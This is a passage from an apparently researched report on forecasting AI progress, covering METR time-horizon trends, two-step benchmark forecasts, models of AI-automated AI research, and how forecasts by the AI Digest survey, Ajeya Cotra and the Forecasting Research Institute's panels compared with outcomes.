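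A long window contains more models, so one odd result matters less, but it averages over periods in which companies built models differently. A short window is closer to present practice but leaves few points. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for its revised suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether firms will build software instead of buying it, estimates a doubling time of 129 days from models released since 2023, with a 95% interval from 102 to 154. In the example above, that interval alone produces forecasts from 30 to 74 hours.

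Starting the window at a particular date is easier to justify if something changed then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers tested eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early models' results, measured its error in predicting later ones, then added the next model and repeated the process.

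On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the WeirdML index, a single line did best. This may be because its tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for, or because the index has little data from before reasoning models appeared.

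This supports giving more weight to the years since 2024, at least for programming and mathematics, but it does not establish the growth rate. Several curves that bend upwards predicted the three measures about as well as the two lines did. Such curves can be nearly identical over the past but give very different forecasts five years out, so past scores are not enough to choose between them.

### Forecasting in two steps

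A benchmark score cannot follow a straight line for long, because it stops at 100%. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few unsolved tasks remain. In two-step forecasting, the forecaster first uses a straight line to predict the general ability of future models from their release dates, then converts that ability into a score.

Suppose the best models have an ability rating of 1,300, the rating rises by 100 points a year, and models rated 1,300 solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks. Suppose also that the odds of success double with every 50 points. The odds are now 40 to 60, or 0.67. In a year the rating is 1,400 and the odds are four times as high, which gives a score of 73%. In two years the score is 91%. The rating gains the same amount each year, but the score gains 33 points and then 18.

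Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six versions of this idea in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Each version started from either a model's release date or the amount of computing power used to train it, then predicted the benchmark score either directly or through one of two measures of general ability. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

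They backtested the methods, meaning they made forecasts from old data and checked them against known results. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They scored only the predictions for record-setting models. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated so that large misses count for more.

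| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Estimating general ability as an intermediate step improved forecasts based on release date, but adding Elo to forecasts based on training compute made them worse. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then the score from Elo, because companies no longer publish how much compute they use and many models lack the scores needed for PC-1.

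They then turned to three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs; Cybench, which tests cybersecurity; and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering. They ran 17 models on the first two with a simple scaffold and used METR's results for the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their scaffold and 62% with the best public one, so they made two forecasts for January 2026.

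| Benchmark | With a simple scaffold | With the best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

They also estimated when agents would reach fixed scores. Their central date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best scaffolds was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Their central date for expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extend further after the central date than before it.

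Pimpale and colleagues assumed that future models would relate to the benchmarks as past ones did. Most of their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs, before companies learned to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer, so they warned that their forecasts could be too low.

### A small model of automated research

The methods so far extend past trends without modeling their causes. That is a problem if the causes are changing, and one of them is, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Several groups have built models in which AI progress affects the pace of later progress. A short one shows how this feedback works.

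METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters. It follows the human labour L that goes into AI research, the available compute C, and the software efficiency S, which measures how much more a unit of compute achieves because of better algorithms. Multiplying C by S gives the effective compute of the best AI. This determines f, the share of research tasks that AI can do:

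f = σ( v (log(C × S) − log E) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains automate the rest.

People then concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do, so the labour on each of those tasks rises from L to L/(1 − f). It doubles when AI does half the tasks and grows a hundredfold when AI does 99%. Labour and compute together produce better software:

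dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The new S raises f, which frees more labour and raises S again.

The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and they weaken the loop. With α = 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, four times as much labour raises research output by only 41%, because researchers must still wait for compute to run their experiments. The exponent β represents ideas becoming harder to find. After S grows tenfold, the same research effort produces half as much percentage growth as before if β is 0.3, and a tenth as much if β is 1.

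Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of the tasks. In the projection, the number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. With these inputs, the median date at which AI does 99% of AI research falls in 2032.

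β and the speed of automation, v, affect that date most. Even setting β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Slow automation alone pushes the median past 2036 only if raising the automated share from 50% to 73% requires software to become more than about 37 times as efficient. The balance between labour and compute matters little, because both are growing fast. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it.

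This conclusion is less secure than the narrow spread of dates suggests. Kwa built the model in about fifteen hours and calls its parameter values educated guesses. The runs vary these values, but they all use the same equations, and nearly all include several years of rapid growth in compute. However, he deliberately made some assumptions cautious. For example, AI never does quite all of the research, and success at one task cannot make up for a lack of progress at another.

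### The AI Futures Model

Kwa simplified a larger, 33-parameter model from the group behind *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains the larger model's structure. The inputs include the growth of compute and human labour, the trend in METR's time horizons, and estimates of how much AI already helps researchers. The main output is how far AI can automate and speed up AI software research over time, along with dates for several milestones.

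In the first of the model's three stages, AI takes over programming. The original version adjusts METR's trend for changes in the inputs and extends it to a time horizon at which, the authors guess, an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. Faster programming lets the company run experiments sooner, which improves its software and brings that point closer.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can still help when compute limits how many experiments the company can run. Faster programming helps less and less at that point. The stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher and can do all of the company's AI research.

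The third stage covers progress after AI has fully automated the research. Progress accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If ideas get harder faster, the burst of progress fades until the company obtains more compute. The simulations run the model many times with parameter values drawn from ranges, some based on data and the rest on intuition. In some runs, the step from fully automated research to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work) takes months, and in others it stalls.

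The most influential setting in the first stage is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing it could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. To see why, suppose the next doubling takes four months. If all later doublings take the same time, ten take 40 months. If each takes 10% longer than the last, ten take 64 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

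The group that built the model has a reasonable argument for an infinite horizon. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and no finite horizon would then describe it. But a few years of noisy data aren't enough to determine how quickly the doubling times are shortening. The group has since added starting points that don't use time horizons, and it now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

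### Reasons the curve might bend down

Progress has depended on a very fast expansion of compute, which may not last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do. They assumed that time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. Under these assumptions, their growth rates must be proportional:

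future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, agents reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

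As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They did not consider the result decisive. The theory also leaves out research labour, so by assumption it excludes the feedback that drives the AI Futures Model. Horizon growth sped up after 2024 without a matching jump in compute growth. *METR Time Horizons* suggests this means progress depends less on compute than people had thought.

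That author nonetheless expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which at first used little compute. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. If it already uses half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large, so further gains would require much more compute. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 doesn't show this slowdown, but companies may still be approaching the point where reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute.

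Training data could also run short. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. One of its authors expects that modelling data separately would make the predicted milestones slightly later, especially where models cannot learn from data that other models produce.

### Reasons it might bend up

The main argument for acceleration is that AI now speeds up the work that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct investigation so far. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. It also reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check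 much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from both software and training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling its pace requires nine times as much labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so the necessary boost keeps rising. Cotra estimates this boost at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

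The estimate depends on the equal weighting. Kwa's ranges give labour a smaller role, which would make the necessary boost larger. Staff may also overestimate how much their tools help them.

Even a real doubling need not lead to runaway growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He concluded that the link from better AI to labour is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the link from labour to effort only slightly, because a doubling without a compute shortage rules out the most pessimistic views but not a later shortage. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, and adding researchers cannot replace those runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential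 RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, but this observation applies to the conditions of 2026.

### When long tasks split into short ones

Time horizons could also rise sharply without any acceleration in ability, because longer projects are easier to split into shorter tasks. Cotra makes this argument in a post republished on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work divides a little better, a month's work divides well, and teams routinely share a year's work. Cotra suggests that most software projects of many person-months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

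If large projects can be split into tasks of two weeks or less, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide the work and keep records, and other agents would do the pieces. Even if a project would take one person years, no agent would have to do anything harder than a two-week task. Many apparently long tasks would then resemble METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems.

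Solo time, the hours one person would need, would then stop measuring difficulty. A colleague of Cotra's proposed using the calendar time a large team would need instead. Suppose a team needs 30 hours for a 40-hour job, because little of the work can be split up, and 150 hours for a 2,000-hour job. The second job takes fifty times as much solo time as the first but only five times as much team time. If agents' horizon in team time doubles at a steady rate, their horizon in solo time will double more than twice as fast over that range. METR's original tasks were too short to show this, because solo time and team time are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours.

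Cotra doubts that the extreme version is true, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* adds that many large programs consist of separate chores, which agents can finish one by one. Systems that run many processes at once, and programs built around difficult algorithms, are harder to build in small steps. A forecast of agents doing "year-long tasks" therefore needs to name the kind of task, since agents may be able to complete a large project made of chores years before they can complete a year-long search for one new idea.

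### What the error bands cover

The shaded band usually drawn around a projection covers only the kinds of uncertainty that the forecaster put into the calculation, though readers tend to take it as the full range of reasonable outcomes. Malo and colleagues made theirs by drawing 10,000 random samples of models, fitting a line to each and shading the middle 90% of the results. Their band shows how much the projection depends on which models are in the data. They point out that it does not include uncertainty about METR's tasks. It also does not cover the choice of starting year or the possibility that the trend will change.

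The choice of curve is a separate source of error, which METR (2026) discussed in a March note on its modelling assumptions. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which tend to make it too flat, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* gives an example of a 50% horizon that was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but its failures on every task in the two-to-four-hour range pulled the curve down, so METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

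A band around a benchmark trend also doesn't account for the difference between the benchmark and ordinary work. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did. If that holds up, people who use benchmark trends to predict workplace effects overestimate both the length of the horizons and how fast they grow.

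Models of causes have wider bands because many parameters vary at once, but the equations usually stay fixed. In August 2026, even the most aggressive distribution from the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment. They took this as a sign that their model needed correcting, though the inference could be wrong and unlikely events do happen. A year earlier, Lifland had moved his own median later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes. Such mistakes can make a forecast too early or too late, so a planner should widen the range at both ends.

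### How backtests can mislead

Backtesting measures real errors, including those from a badly chosen curve, but only for the forecast distances and conditions in the data. Some of the test periods used by Pimpale and colleagues lasted just two months, so their typical error of 9.5 points is weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast one or two years ahead. They also tested the methods on question-answering benchmarks and then applied one to agents. When forecasters compare several methods on a small set of models and choose one with a low error, part of its advantage may be luck.

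Hindsight can also affect which curves forecasters choose to test. Epoch AI fitted each curve without the later results, but its researchers included separate lines for reasoning models because they already knew that such models had arrived and mattered. A forecaster in 2023 would have had no reason to draw the second line. The data may contain hindsight too, because anyone who backtests a time-horizon forecast today will probably use the revised estimates of January 2026 rather than those available when the forecast was made.

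Backtesting is least useful for modeling the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Kwa considered testing his model on the years before 2026 but decided this was probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. A model without any feedback could fit those years equally well. The only way to test a model with feedback is to record its forecasts and later compare them with what happened.

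## How forecasts made a year ahead turned out

Several groups have recorded dated forecasts about AI and later checked them against events. Most looked about a year ahead, which is also how far ahead many organisations set budgets. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran one of the most detailed of these exercises for 2025.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering, who could each skip questions. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters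 gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Five of the questions concerned benchmarks. Three of these benchmarks came from the two-step study, including RE-Bench, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The organisers added OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The last two covered public opinion and annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

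| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI rates cybersecurity risk medium or higher | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk high or higher | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
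| OpenAI rates persuasion risk high or higher | Medium | 40% chance | No result (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| OpenAI rates model autonomy risk medium or higher | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

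The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch AI first recorded an OSWorld score of 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but later corrected the score to 72.6%, which makes the error almost 13 points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores come from different tests.

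The accurate overall forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it came from pooling two groups that erred in opposite directions. In December, before the forecast year began and while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. About a third of the ranked forecasters had answered before the announcement, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

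Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that scores would be high because companies train their models to do well on it, and others because benchmark scores rise quickly once they reach the middle of their S-shaped curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and cannot fully explain why scores fell below the forecasts. Faulty questions probably aren't the reason, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

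### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and revenue

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Part of the error in the Cybench forecast came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

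The written explanations suggest two more causes. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Anthropic did publish the winning result, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had been able to reproduce.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, again partly because the starting point was out of date. The starting figure given to respondents, $4.7 billion, relied on an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the three companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. From that corrected starting point, revenue grew about 4.8-fold, which is 1.4 times the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.4 gives 1.9, so the old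 data and the unexpected growth contributed about equally to the error.

Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which is lower when revenue is rising. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because anyone who multiplied the figure in the question by an expected growth rate would get the same answer under either reading. Cotra misread the question, but concluded that she had calculated her forecast by the same method.

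In 2025, benchmark scores rose roughly as fast as a very optimistic group with short timelines had expected, while revenue rose much faster than they forecast. The revenue result runs against a common view, argued by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become more impressive at the pace expected by people with short timelines and more useful at the pace expected by people with long ones. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since firms also pay for trials that prove useless, but the result shows that commercial effects can exceed forecasts as well as fall short of them.

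### Danger ratings and public concern

OpenAI raised its ratings in all three areas where the questions had an answer. The median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% give an average Brier score of 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from forecasting 50% every time. These forecasts show no sign of skill, but three questions are too few to judge it.

The 30% forecast, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reduced accuracy the most. OpenAI's standard covered models that could either devise truly new threats or give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition. Many respondents argued that models would not meet the first, and Epoch AI believes they were right. The outcome was also hard to judge because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025. The following month, Binksmith and colleagues still expected to leave this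 question unresolved.

Public concern about AI rose less than forecasters expected. The few who predicted more than 5% thought job losses and safety worries would push AI up the list of national problems. Epoch AI suspects that many others simply chose a small round number.

### Early and late timelines did about equally well

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. On the five benchmarks, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group 0.059. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

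The AI Futures Project observes that the forecasters' median date for human-level machines was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right. It says this would "naively" suggest that the world is on course for 2030. However, the late group's accuracy supports later dates just as much.

The two groups can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI names this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), both the experts and the generalists said they would learn little from above-human scores on RE-Bench about whether AI progress was about to accelerate, because many already expected models to saturate the benchmark by 2027. Evidence that AI systems did better than researchers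 on open-ended, month-long projects would have changed their forecasts more.

### The two-step study against the outcomes

In February 2025, a few weeks after the AI Digest survey closed, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026. Scores from the end of 2025 are close enough to that date to check the forecasts.

| Benchmark | Two-step forecast | AI Digest median | Best score at end of 2025 |
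|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (simple scaffold) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, a formula and a crowd made nearly the same forecasts. The formula's forecasts were off by 6 and 16 points, roughly in line with its typical backtest error of 9.5 points.

The RE-Bench comparison is a less fair test of the formula, because Pimpale and colleagues had no results from agents with carefully tuned scaffolds and warned that 0.73 might be too low. An agent reached expert level about a year before their central date. That was within their 95% interval, but the interval was nearly eight years wide, so few plausible outcomes would have fallen outside it.

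They had also warned that newer models, which compute for longer before answering, might beat all the forecasts. These models did beat the forecast for Cybench, but not the one for SWE-bench Verified. A planner who had raised every forecast to allow for them would have improved the Cybench forecast but made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. She reviewed her answers in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and had underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of 2026. Her median for combined annualised revenue was $110 billion, and this time she gave a wide range, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

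Her median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Her median was a little above what METR's trend since 2019 implied, because recent progress might have been faster. The trend since 2023 implied a figure at the very top of her range. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of starting year, and she had leaned towards the longer, slower trend.

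By early March, she considered the forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also found that agents had improved at coding faster than its forecasters had expected.

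Her revision rested partly on a noisy estimate. The low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about the same as its estimate for the previous model. She also considered the browsers and compilers that agents had written. In November, using new tasks, METR estimated the best agents at about a working week, roughly the top of her January range and well short of 100 hours. She may have started too low and then corrected too far, though the tasks had changed and the year was not over.

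Cotra also described an easier and a harder task in each of five kinds of work. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August she scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Kind of work | Easier task (about 80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (about 20%) | Status on 13 August |
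|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of festival quality lasting over ten minutes | Not done |
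| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent text game, or a story game better than a good existing one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Unclear, but done "in spirit" |

Progress in mathematics clearly exceeded her expectations. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. The doubt about the journal paper concerned the writing, since several people told her that agents still needed help to explain their results well enough.

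Progress in logistics only roughly matched the forecast. Cotra thought every component of planning a birthday party seemed to exist, but she found no documented case of an agent doing it all. Perhaps nobody had thought a party worth the effort of setting up the software. That would not explain the lack of agents planning weddings, for which she saw a clear market. She blamed their poor reliability and judgement. Checking an agent's work afterwards, as a mathematician can with a proof, does not prevent the problems caused by booking a caterer for the wrong day.

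Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports the milder conclusion that progress was ahead of schedule but still compatible with her original percentages. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August it had completed about three and perhaps one. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI, and that several people she respects had called her January forecasts slightly too optimistic.

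### Answers without written reasoning

A trend forecast can also fail within months. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, measured time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning (called a chain of thought, or CoT). Its median projection, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that these horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the same tests to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and estimated a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

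The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. Astra failed so few of the longer tasks that the usual curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with almost no upper limit. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks Astra had saturated, they got about nine minutes.

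Both figures exceed seven minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone, so the level projected for 2028 probably arrived about two years early. This is less certain because the appendix gives Astra a median horizon of only two to three minutes on the 16 benchmarks that still allowed a separate estimate, about the same as the overall figure for the earlier GPT-5.5. However, that median is biased downwards because the 16 benchmarks exclude the tests on which Astra did best.

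### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

AI Digest's respondents were enthusiasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asks a broader range of people, including domain experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions).

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Language models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks, and AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave these outcomes.

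| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters greatly overestimated progress in cheap green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' poor results on AI reflect a weakness in that subject.

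The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

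Progress that was expected to take five years thus came almost at once, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so they were off by about three.

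The panel's forecasts of time horizons are a better test, because they concern agents and a longer record. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians were only about 10% and 13% higher than METR's figure, with more than seven months of the year left.

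The experts' figure matches a doubling every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate and by then out of date. The 4.3-month rate since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. The longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. Asked when an agent would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Even if task length doubled only every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027, so the panel was in effect predicting a slowdown. That may yet happen, but forecasters should give a reason for expecting it, because simple extrapolation had a better record.

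### Few independent tests

For each forecast, AI Digest's respondents could give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Averaged over the seven numerical questions, 77% of the ranges contained it, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would give. The share varied from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. All the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome, so the 906 ranges amount to only seven tests of calibration. If two or three of those outcomes had been different, the same people might have looked badly overconfident.

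Different forecasters also make the same mistakes. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, small groups answering AI Digest's questions predicted $16.3 billion in revenue and 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the survey's medians. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, 85% for mid-2025 when the actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. These forecasters read the same news and start from the same published scores, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

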